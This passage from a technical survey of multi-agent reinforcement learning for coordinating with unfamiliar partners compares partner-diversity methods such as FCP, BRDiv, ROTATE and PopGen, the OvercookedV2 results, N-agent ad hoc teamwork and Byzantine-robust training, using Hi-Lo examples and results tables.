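FCP leaves it to chance whether separate runs find different conventions. Later methods reward variety directly during partner training, but they define variety differently.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a bonus for the *entropy* of the population's average behaviour. Entropy measures unpredictability: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The partners maximise

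self-play payoff + α × H(average policy)

where H is entropy, α sets the size of the bonus, and the average policy is what an observer would expect from a partner drawn at random from the population.

This bonus has a weakness, which is that the average can be unpredictable because the partners differ or because each one acts randomly. TrajeDi, another method from 2021, uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which subtracts the second part:

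self-play payoff + α × [H(average) − average of the partners' own H]

TrajeDi also measures whole sequences of play instead of single actions.

Both bonuses can still reward differences that don't matter. One partner in Hi-Lo might choose high 90% of the time and another 50%. They behave differently, but the best response to both is high, so an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. BRDiv, short for best response diversity, instead looks for partners who require different responses. It trains pairs of agents that do well together and badly with members of other pairs, so in outline it maximises

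self-play payoff − α × cross-play payoff

The next table applies all three measures to a single round of Hi-Lo with a population of two:

| Population | Self-play payoff | Entropy of average policy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cross-play payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always high | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both random | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| One always high, one always low | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

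The entropy bonus is as large for two coin-tossers as for two partners with opposite habits, although the coin-tossers' lower self-play payoff reduces their overall score. The other two objectives clearly favour the last population if α is large enough, which for BRDiv means above 1/4. The low-player earns less in self-play than a high-player would, so gaining variety means losing some quality under every objective here.

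BRDiv depends on a good choice of α. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) introduced L-BRDiv, which replaces this fixed weight with constraints. Each agent must do better with its own partner than with any other, and each partner must do better with its own agent than with any other, by at least a set margin. L-BRDiv adjusts a separate weight for each constraint during training. The goal is to approximate a *minimum coverage set*, the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. For one round of Hi-Lo, this set is "high" and "low", because for every p, one of the two is a best response. In a repeated game the set is far larger, since partners can react to what the agent does.

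### Partners who spoil the game

A pair can lower its cross-play payoff by learning a different convention or by recognising outsiders and refusing to work with them. BRDiv's objective does not distinguish between the two. For example, consider a partner in ten-round Hi-Lo who starts with low. If the agent also starts with low, the partner chooses high from then on. Otherwise, the partner chooses high with probability 1/3 in every later round, so the agent averages 2/3 per round whatever it does. An agent that knows the signal earns 19, while one that starts with high earns 6 on average. The objective scores this partner much higher than one that always chooses low, but an agent learns little from it except to start with low.

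CoMeDi, which also minimises cross-play payoffs, guards against this with *mixed play*. The partner starts a game with an outsider and then continues it with its usual teammate, so spoiling the game for the outsider also hurts the partner.

Wang and colleagues deal with the problem in ROTATE, which also stops treating the population as fixed. ROTATE alternates between two steps. It first creates a new partner with whom the current agent does badly, and then trains the agent with that partner and all the earlier ones, drawn uniformly. The partner's objective starts from the agent's *cooperative regret*:

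regret = (payoff of the best response to the partner) − (payoff of the current agent with the partner)

This is the regret of the previous section, extended to a whole game.

But regret alone also rewards the spoiler in Hi-Lo. An agent that starts with high and then copies would have a regret of 13 with the spoiler and only 1 with an honest low-player. Wang and colleagues first add a bonus, with weight λ, for what the best response could earn with the partner. They prove that a partner who maximises the total must then allow a best response to earn at least

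λ ÷ (λ + 1) × (the most any partner allows) + 1 ÷ (λ + 1) × (the least the agent earns with any partner)

With λ at 3, this is a payoff of at least 15 out of a possible 20 in ten-round Hi-Lo. The spoiler passes, since a best response to it earns 19. The bonus counts payoffs only for play that begins at the start of the game, and the spoiler misbehaves only after opening moves that a best response avoids.

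ROTATE solves this problem by measuring regret and competence at every state the partner visits, including those it reaches with the current agent. After a wrong start with the spoiler, even the best agent can earn only 6 in the remaining nine rounds. The spoiler therefore loses part of its competence bonus in those rounds, and it gains no regret because the current agent also earns 6.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reasoning. In their five-round game, either player can choose to "sabotage", which lowers both players' payoffs by 1 and ends the game. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 non-terminal states. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

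In the main test, agents played level-based foraging and the five classic Overcooked kitchens with 9 to 13 held-out partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, the Overcooked kitchen Asymmetric Advantages, each player can make soup alone, and the best agent was one trained against partners who minimised its payoff. FCP and CoMeDi also did well, while BRDiv did comparatively badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that FCP did well partly because some of the held-out partners came from ordinary independent training, much like FCP's own population.

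The most helpful partners were not always the best for training. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a very large competence bonus raised the agent's scores with its training partners but lowered them with held-out partners. In the foraging game, a larger bonus raised both. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes another attempt to target an agent's current weaknesses instead of training it with a population built in advance.

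### What Overcooked measures

Most of this evidence comes from Overcooked, where two agents can get a low cross-play score without having learned incompatible conventions. For example, one agent may put a plate on an unusual counter, and the other may fail only because it has never seen a plate there.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separated the two explanations. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, and another ten by self-play in games that began from situations collected when different agents had played together. No agent ever trained with another, so they couldn't develop shared conventions. Two of the five kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. The scores in the other three were:

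| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varying the starting states during training more than doubled the cross-play scores in two Overcooked kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations and that the game isn't a suitable test of coordination with strangers. This conclusion is a little too strong. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but it fell only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring, and differing conventions may explain part of what remains.

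Their result suggests a different explanation for FCP's success. Training with a varied population gives an agent a prior over partners, but it also exposes the agent to more situations in the kitchen, which could help even if the agent never works out who its partner is. OvercookedV2, the researchers' replacement for Overcooked, hides some information from players, such as which recipe to cook, so they have to interpret each other's behaviour. Experience of more situations wasn't enough for agents to coordinate well in OvercookedV2.

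### Does a more diverse population help?

Saeed Hedayatian and colleagues tested the value of diversity directly in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used a search method called *quality diversity* to find competent teams that differed in how often they did certain jobs, such as picking up onions. They then trained agents with this population and with four existing ones, and tested the agents in six kitchens with partners they had not trained with. In one of the four existing populations, HSP, each partner has random preferences over the jobs in the kitchen.

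| Population | Variation in skill | Variation in jobs done | Loss when the partner changes | Score with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The population with the most varied behaviour produced the worst agent. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between variation in jobs and the final score was −0.4.

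This is good evidence against simply maximising a measure of behavioural diversity, but weaker evidence that diversity doesn't matter. The quality diversity population varied much less in skill than the others. Its members all came from one trained agent and differed only in the last layer of the network, so it had no equivalent of FCP's beginners, which made a big difference in the 2021 experiment. Without this population, the correlation becomes slightly positive, at 0.2. HSP's first place is also less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's designers made the held-out partners by a similar method.

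The fourth column shows what happened when Hedayatian and colleagues replaced the agent's partner halfway through a game with another from the training population. The change should hurt an agent that has been learning about its first partner, but not one that treats all partners alike. Agents trained with HSP lost the most performance, and those trained with the quality diversity population lost none. The quality diversity agents had apparently learned a single policy for all partners, so training against a varied population doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its memory as the Bayesian argument predicts.

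The researchers propose this measure as a better guide than diversity because its rank correlation with the final score was 0.7. But with only five populations, two unrelated rankings would correlate at least this strongly about 12% of the time.

Explicitly modelling the partner doesn't always help either. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a plain best response to a population did better in Forced Coordination than two more elaborate methods. One of those was the paper's own method, which identifies the partner's strategy and adapts to it.

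### Many kitchens instead of many partners

An agent trained in one kitchen usually fails in another, even if it has trained with many partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the kitchen instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained a single agent by self-play for 3 billion steps in kitchens it generated. With human partners, this agent scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it above every other method.

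They also used a simpler game in which two players score by going to different target squares. A score of 1 means earning the highest possible reward at every step. An ideal partner would score 0.955 because it needs a few steps to reach its square. The agent trained across layouts scored 0.931 with new partners in a layout it had never seen. FCP learned to adapt to its partner in the one layout it trained on but failed when the layout changed slightly.

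The population-as-prior argument doesn't explain this result, because the agent trained only with copies of itself. Jha and colleagues suggest that varied tasks teach general norms of cooperation. The *OvercookedV2* experiment suggests a more modest explanation, that few situations are unfamiliar to an agent that has played billions of games in different kitchens.

Training on varied tasks doesn't always prepare an agent for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a foraging game in which both players must go to the same one of two places. With new partners and new locations, an agent trained only across environments earned about half as much as one trained across both environments and partners. The paper's method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains six agents by self-play in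 many kitchens and saves early, middle and late checkpoints of each. A new agent then trains with these checkpoints as partners, also in many kitchens. It must also predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

In Overcooked, 73 people played with CECP and five other agents in two kitchens. CECP had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Participants also found it the most adaptable. Its training population wasn't especially diverse, scoring 0.30 on a Jensen-Shannon measure averaged over the five classic kitchens, compared with 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for the maximum entropy population and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population, because CECP also trained with more kitchens and the prediction task, and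 removing the prediction task clearly lowered its cross-play scores.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a trained agent forms something like a belief about its partner. A simple statistical model could predict from the agent's memory whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and its predictions became more accurate as the game went on. The same approach failed with an agent trained only across environments. The agent also used this information in at least one situation, where it took an onion to the nearest pot if its partner was skilled but finished filling another pot itself if its partner was a beginner. When the researchers applied the same model to games with people, the players classed as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose. The memory seems to hold a rough estimate of skill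 rather than a detailed posterior over individual partners.

### Language models as partners

Language models can help create partners as well as be partners. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PopGen* that the usual measures of diversity don't capture what people would call a different strategy. For example, a measure based on movements would treat two cooks who only carry onions as different if they took different routes around the kitchen. In PopGen, a language model writes descriptions of distinct ways to play, then turns each into a program. Another model checks whether the program behaves as described, and the first revises it if it doesn't.

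Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with these partners in four games and tested them with hand-written partners that the language models had never seen. PopGen's agents had the highest average scores in all four games. In Overcooked, they divided their effort almost evenly between four jobs, while agents trained with other populations tended to specialise. PopGen's agents also had the highest average scores with the worst held-out partner, but their lead was clear only in a hunting game, where they scored 1.33 and the next best method scored 1.07. In a game about choosing a meeting place, the scores were 1.41 and 1.40. In Overcooked, they were 31.2 and 11.2, but PopGen's score had a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs.

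Like PopGen's own partners, the held-out partners were programs built around recognisable strategies, so the test may have favoured PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues didn't test their agents with people.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the unfamiliar partner, with prompts that made it agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The average scores were 110.6 for FCP, 133.7 for the maximum entropy method, 158.6 for GAMMA and 186.9 for the paper's own method, which is meant to steer the team as well as adapt to it. The new method beat FCP in all 18 combinations of personality, kitchen and team size, and the maximum entropy method in 13. Three personalities of one small model are a narrow sample of unfamiliar partners, but they came from outside every training population.

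In these tests, partners communicate only through their actions. *The Collaboration Gap* notes that past work on ad hoc teamwork often allowed no messages, or only a restricted set that both sides already knew. Partners who can talk could agree on a convention, and an agent's prior would then matter much less.

### A prior that nobody stated

A designer who uses HBA has to write down a prior, which a colleague can object to. Training against a population also gives the agent a prior, but this prior is often an accident of how the partners were made. If eight of ten training runs happen to settle on low in Hi-Lo, the agent starts with low. Forty more runs with the same proportions would enlarge the population without changing the agent's behaviour.

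The designer can change the weights, but must choose them carefully. Both PopGen and the maximum entropy method draw partners more often if the agent scores poorly with them. In the ten-round example, the agent that plays low first scores 18 with high-players and 10 with low-players, so this rule would give more weight to low-players. But 10 is the most any agent could earn with them, while a different first move would earn 20 with high-players. Sampling by regret would correctly give more weight to high-players. Wang and colleagues worry that even this could concentrate training on partners whose regret the agent can't reduce, so ROTATE samples uniformly and relies on the partner generator to find the agent's weaknesses.

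Even a well-chosen prior can make an agent overconfident. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". An agent that meets a partner unlike any in its training population will treat it as a familiar one, with no extra caution. The paper proposes training methods that make agents respond to a lack of knowledge, and tests them on simple decision problems.

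Many experiments can't detect these problems, because the held-out partners come from the same source as the training partners. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for instance, the agent trains with 16 partners and is tested with 16 new ones generated by the same procedure. This tests whether the agent has memorised its partners, but not whether the population covers the strangers it might meet. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that FCP's performance fell when the procedure for making partners changed, while the performance of agents trained with partners based on the limits of human perception and movement did not. This advantage has not yet been tested with people.

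A population made without human data can also lack a convention that people find obvious. Suppose a programmer simulating Schelling's card game numbers the cards, so that simulated players can tell the three tens apart although real players can't. Separate self-play runs will then settle on different tens. An agent trained with these partners will always choose a ten, because none of its skilled partners choose the nine. It would score nothing with people who choose the nine, as most did in the Amsterdam experiment. Adding more self-play partners wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the simulated game.

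Strouse and colleagues found that FCP did better with people than an agent trained on human data, but that agent had a single partner, a model built from half of a small set of recorded games, while FCP had 96. The comparison shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with one imperfect imitation of a human, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human data, and warn that FCP may produce poor partners if the game's rewards don't match how people approach the task. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two in a method called GAMMA, which trains a model to generate new partners from simulated play and then adjusts it with a small amount of human data. This lets a designer move the prior towards the people the agent will meet.

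## Training several agents together to work among strangers

An agent trained with fixed partners is a benefactor. Agents in ad hoc teamwork are usually trained this way, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. To give agents Bacharach's objective, a designer has to train all the team members together and sometimes replace some of them with strangers.

### Bacharach's objective as a training setup

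Before each training game, suppose the designer fills each seat independently, with a copy of the learner with probability ω and with a stranger otherwise. All the copies follow the same policy π, which may depend on the seat. Training adjusts π to maximise

J(π) = Σ over T of (the probability that copies fill exactly the seats in T) × (the expected U when they do)

Gold and Sugden evaluate a protocol in the same way. The copies correspond to their team members, and the strangers to non-members. The researchers discussed below don't present their work as team reasoning, so this comparison is an inference.

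Take Hi-Lo with ω = 1/2 and strangers who always choose low, and let x be the probability that a copy chooses high. Each seat then produces high with probability x/2, so

J = 2(x/2)² + (1 − x/2)² = 0.75x² − x + 1.

J is 1 if copies always choose low and 0.75 if they always choose high. Its lowest value is 2/3, at x = 2/3. Neural networks usually learn by gradient training, which repeatedly makes a small change in whichever direction raises the objective. If x starts above 2/3, that direction is up, so training ends with the copies always choosing high, the worse of the two solutions. Training with fixed partners behaves differently:

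| What training changes | Value of high | Value of low | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, with frozen members who choose high | 1 | 0.5 | high |
| One agent, with frozen members who choose low | 0 | 1 | low |
| All the copies together | 0.75 | 1 | high from above 2/3, low from below |

Training with frozen partners can't get stuck, but the result depends on what the designer assumed the members would do. Training the copies together removes that assumption and evaluates the whole protocol correctly, but it can still settle on the wrong protocol.

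To see why, let h be the probability that a seat produces high. The slope of J is 2ω × [2h − (1 − h)], and the bracketed term is what a benefactor would gain by choosing high instead of low. Each small training step therefore moves toward the choice a benefactor would make, given what the copies currently do. The high solution is one of the equilibria among benefactors that a team would reject, and both copies would have to make a large change at once to leave it.

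The result of training depends on the starting point. An untrained policy with x near 1/2 would end at low, which is correct here. Starting at exactly 1/2 leads to the better solution at every ω in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma (except at the thresholds, where the two solutions tie), because J is a parabola and training climbs from the midpoint towards the higher end. But if a designer trained the agent in self-play before adding strangers, the agent would start near x = 1 and stay there.

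Training from an unbiased start can still lead to a worse policy, as Schelling's card game shows. Suppose every seat holds a copy, and the copies can't tell the three tens apart. If they start by picking cards at random, they take a ten with probability 0.75. Above about 0.73, training moves them towards always taking a ten, although always taking the nine would give them a higher payoff. The designer's best protection is to train from several starting points and keep the policy with the highest J.

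The designer also has to decide how to fill the seats, and this choice settles the earlier question of which cases to count. If the learner always holds one seat and a copy fills the other with probability ω, high and low tie at ω = 1/2 in this example, which is the threshold for a protocol that counts only cases where the reasoner is a member. If the designer fills both seats at random, the threshold is Bacharach's 2/3.

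### N-agent ad hoc teamwork

Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar training problem in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They imagine a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, some from company A and some from company B. Company A's designers control only their own robots but want any mixed team to do well. In each game, the designers control N of the team's M agents, and training maximises the average team payoff over all these mixtures.

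They use a small game to show why training one agent and copying it isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. With two of them on the team, a single controlled agent wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so training doesn't favor any policy. If two agents are controlled and both choose 1 with the same probability, they win at most 4/9 of the time. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

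In the experiment, each win was worth 3 points and a game lasted 25 rounds:

| | One controlled agent | Two controlled agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained alone, then copied** | 33.4 | 22.5 |
| **Trained together** | 33.5 | 48.9 |
| **Best possible on average** | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The agents trained together shared one network, but it took each agent's number as an input, so it could assign them different roles. Bacharach would call what they learned a protocol.

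For harder tasks, Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm called POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling). Each controlled agent has a network with memory that condenses what the agent has seen and done into a short list of numbers. During training, two other networks learn to predict the teammates' observations and actions from these numbers, so the numbers have to carry information about the teammates. The agent's policy chooses actions based on these numbers and the agent's current observation. A separate value network estimates how well the game will go, and it learns from the experience of both the controlled and the uncontrolled agents.

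The tests were four battles in the video game StarCraft II and a pursuit task with three predators. The uncontrolled agents came from teams trained by five algorithms, which behaved in incompatible ways. In a battle with five Marines, for example, teams from one algorithm scored 18.8 on their own but averaged 9.8 when mixed with teams from the others.

POAM had the highest final scores in three of the five tasks. In the other two, with eight and ten Marines, the same training without the teammate model reached about the same final scores. POAM also did better with new teams, which the same five algorithms had trained from different random starting points, although its scores fell.

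The most relevant baseline was a version of POAM trained with only one controlled agent and then copied into the other seats. It did about as well as POAM when it filled one seat, but fell behind when it filled more. In the ten-Marine battle, it averaged 15.9 when mixed with strangers and only 12.2 in a team made up entirely of its copies, which shows that an agent can learn to work with strangers without learning to work with itself. In a battle with three Stalkers, however, it did slightly better with its copies than with strangers.

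N-agent ad hoc teamwork has most elements of the circumspect schema: a team payoff, a shared policy that acts as a protocol, and training teams that supply the behaviour of non-members. Copies of one network always have the same protocol, whereas Bacharach's members can disagree about theirs if they sense different values of ω.

The main difference is in ω. In the experiments, N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M − 1, so copies fill half the seats on average, but not independently. If one seat holds a copy, the probability that another particular seat does too is 1/3 in a team of three and about 0.59 in a team of ten. In a two-player game N is always 1, so copies never meet and the problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork. The agents also have no separate estimate of ω that a designer could change, so if the proportion of strangers changed after training, they could adapt only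 by recognising their teammates during play.

### Later work on mixed teams

In POAM, each controlled agent acts alone and has to work out from experience who its teammates are. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single network, MAT-NAHT, to choose actions for all the controlled agents. The network receives all their recent observations and actions, then picks their next actions one at a time, taking account of those already picked. In the Stalker battle, MAT-NAHT scored higher with all five kinds of teammate than a version of POAM with a shared value network, and needed less than half as much training. It did worse without its record of past observations, probably because it could no longer tell the kinds of teammate apart.

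This is closer to Bacharach's restricted team reasoning than to the circumspect version, because the network has exact information about which agents it controls. In the Hi-Lo example, two copies that recognised each other could choose high, while a copy paired with a stranger chose low. The expected payoff would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the best circumspect protocol. But the agents need a way to share information during play. Robots from one company may have one, but two people who have just met do not.

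McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) improve the training signal in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* by giving the value network the strangers' histories during training, although the controlled agents still act without them. If the value network lacks this information, training may attribute a poor result to an agent's action when an unhelpful stranger caused it. The researchers prove that the estimates of how good an action is remain correct on average, and that they become less noisy under certain conditions. In experiments, the extra information helped or made no difference. It wouldn't move the Hi-Lo agents away from the worse solution, because reducing the noise in the estimated slope doesn't change its average direction.

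The earlier paper *Shapley Machine* raised a related problem with POAM, that the values it gives to individual agents may not reflect what each contributes. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the team's value into contributions from groups of controlled agents and from groups that include a stranger. They then train each agent's value to satisfy the axioms of the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing a group's payoff. One axiom, Efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the total.

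Adding all the axioms improved POAM in every task except the ten-Marine battle when the new teams came from familiar algorithms. When the teams came from unfamiliar algorithms, a version without the Efficiency axiom usually did as well or better. The problem of dividing credit among teammates has no counterpart in Bacharach's theory, because a team reasoner who has found the best protocol doesn't need to know how much each member contributed.

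### Teammates who may be faulty

The strangers in these experiments want the team to succeed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, instead study teams in which a member may break down or be taken over by an attacker. In a *Byzantine* failure, the faulty agent can do anything, and the others don't know which agent it is.

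Each agent has a type, which is either working or faulty and stays the same throughout a game. In training, nobody is faulty with probability 0.5, and otherwise one agent chosen at random is. The working agents choose their policies to maximise

Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × (the lowest expected team payoff that the faulty agent could cause)

Here θ specifies which agent, if any, is faulty, and H is what an agent has observed. Like Bernhard and Knoll's method, this combines averaging and caution, but all the working agents learn together.

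Li and colleagues call their algorithm EIR-MAPPO. A belief network learns to use an agent's own history to predict which agents are faulty. It is trained on the correct answers, which are available during training, and the agent's policy takes its predictions into account. Meanwhile, an adversary learns to control the faulty agent to do the most damage. The adversary gets five or ten updates for every update to the team, so the team always trains against a nearly worst-case opponent.

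The tests used a two-player matching game, level-based foraging with four players, and a StarCraft battle in which four Marines, one of them possibly faulty, faced three enemies. After training, the researchers froze each team and trained a new adversary against it. EIR-MAPPO scored close to the maximum possible under attack in all three tasks, about as well as a version that was given the faulty agent's identity. When no agent was faulty, EIR-MAPPO did about as well as MAPPO, a standard algorithm with no special protection.

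They also tried random actions, corrupted observations and adversaries trained against other algorithms. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO scored 5.81% higher than the baselines in the matching game, 5.88% higher in foraging and 25.45% higher in StarCraft.

One baseline was EIR-MAPPO without the belief network. In StarCraft, the baseline's agents sometimes retreated because a faulty teammate seemed to be coming to help, which left a badly damaged teammate exposed. EIR-MAPPO's agents concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time and protected their weaker members. This comparison is good evidence that a belief about who is on the team improves play, at least in a long game where agents have time to form one.

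This work has a more explicit counterpart to ω than N-agent ad hoc teamwork does, because the designer states a prior and the agents update it. But the prior of 0.5 is a training choice, not an estimate of how often robots fail. The assumption about non-members is also extreme, since a stranger who always chooses low in Hi-Lo isn't trying to hurt anyone. A team that guards against the worst case can wrongly choose high with such strangers, as in the earlier example.

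Nor does the method guarantee the best protocol. Li and colleagues define a solution as an equilibrium in which each working agent does the best it can given the others' policies, so it is an equilibrium among benefactors. In one round of Hi-Lo with their prior, the objective is

0.5 × (3x² − 2x + 1) + 0.5 × (the smaller of 2x and 1 − x).

The best solution is x = 1, which gives 1. But gradient training that starts between 0 and 1/2 would end at another local solution, x = 1/3, which gives only 2/3. Their proof that training converges assumes a globally stable equilibrium, one that training would reach from any starting point, and this example doesn't have one.

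*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) continues the research on hidden attacks. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) drop the prior. In their method, MARTA, one learned component chooses when a fault occurs and which agent it affects, and another controls the faulty agent, either at random or to do the most harm. They report that MARTA improved robustness in four environments, including foraging and StarCraft.

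MARTA concentrates training on the moments when a fault would matter most, but it has no equivalent of ω. If an adversary like MARTA's could cause a fault in every round of Hi-Lo, the team would do best with the earlier worst-case strategy of choosing high a third of the time, even if real faults happened only once in a million games.
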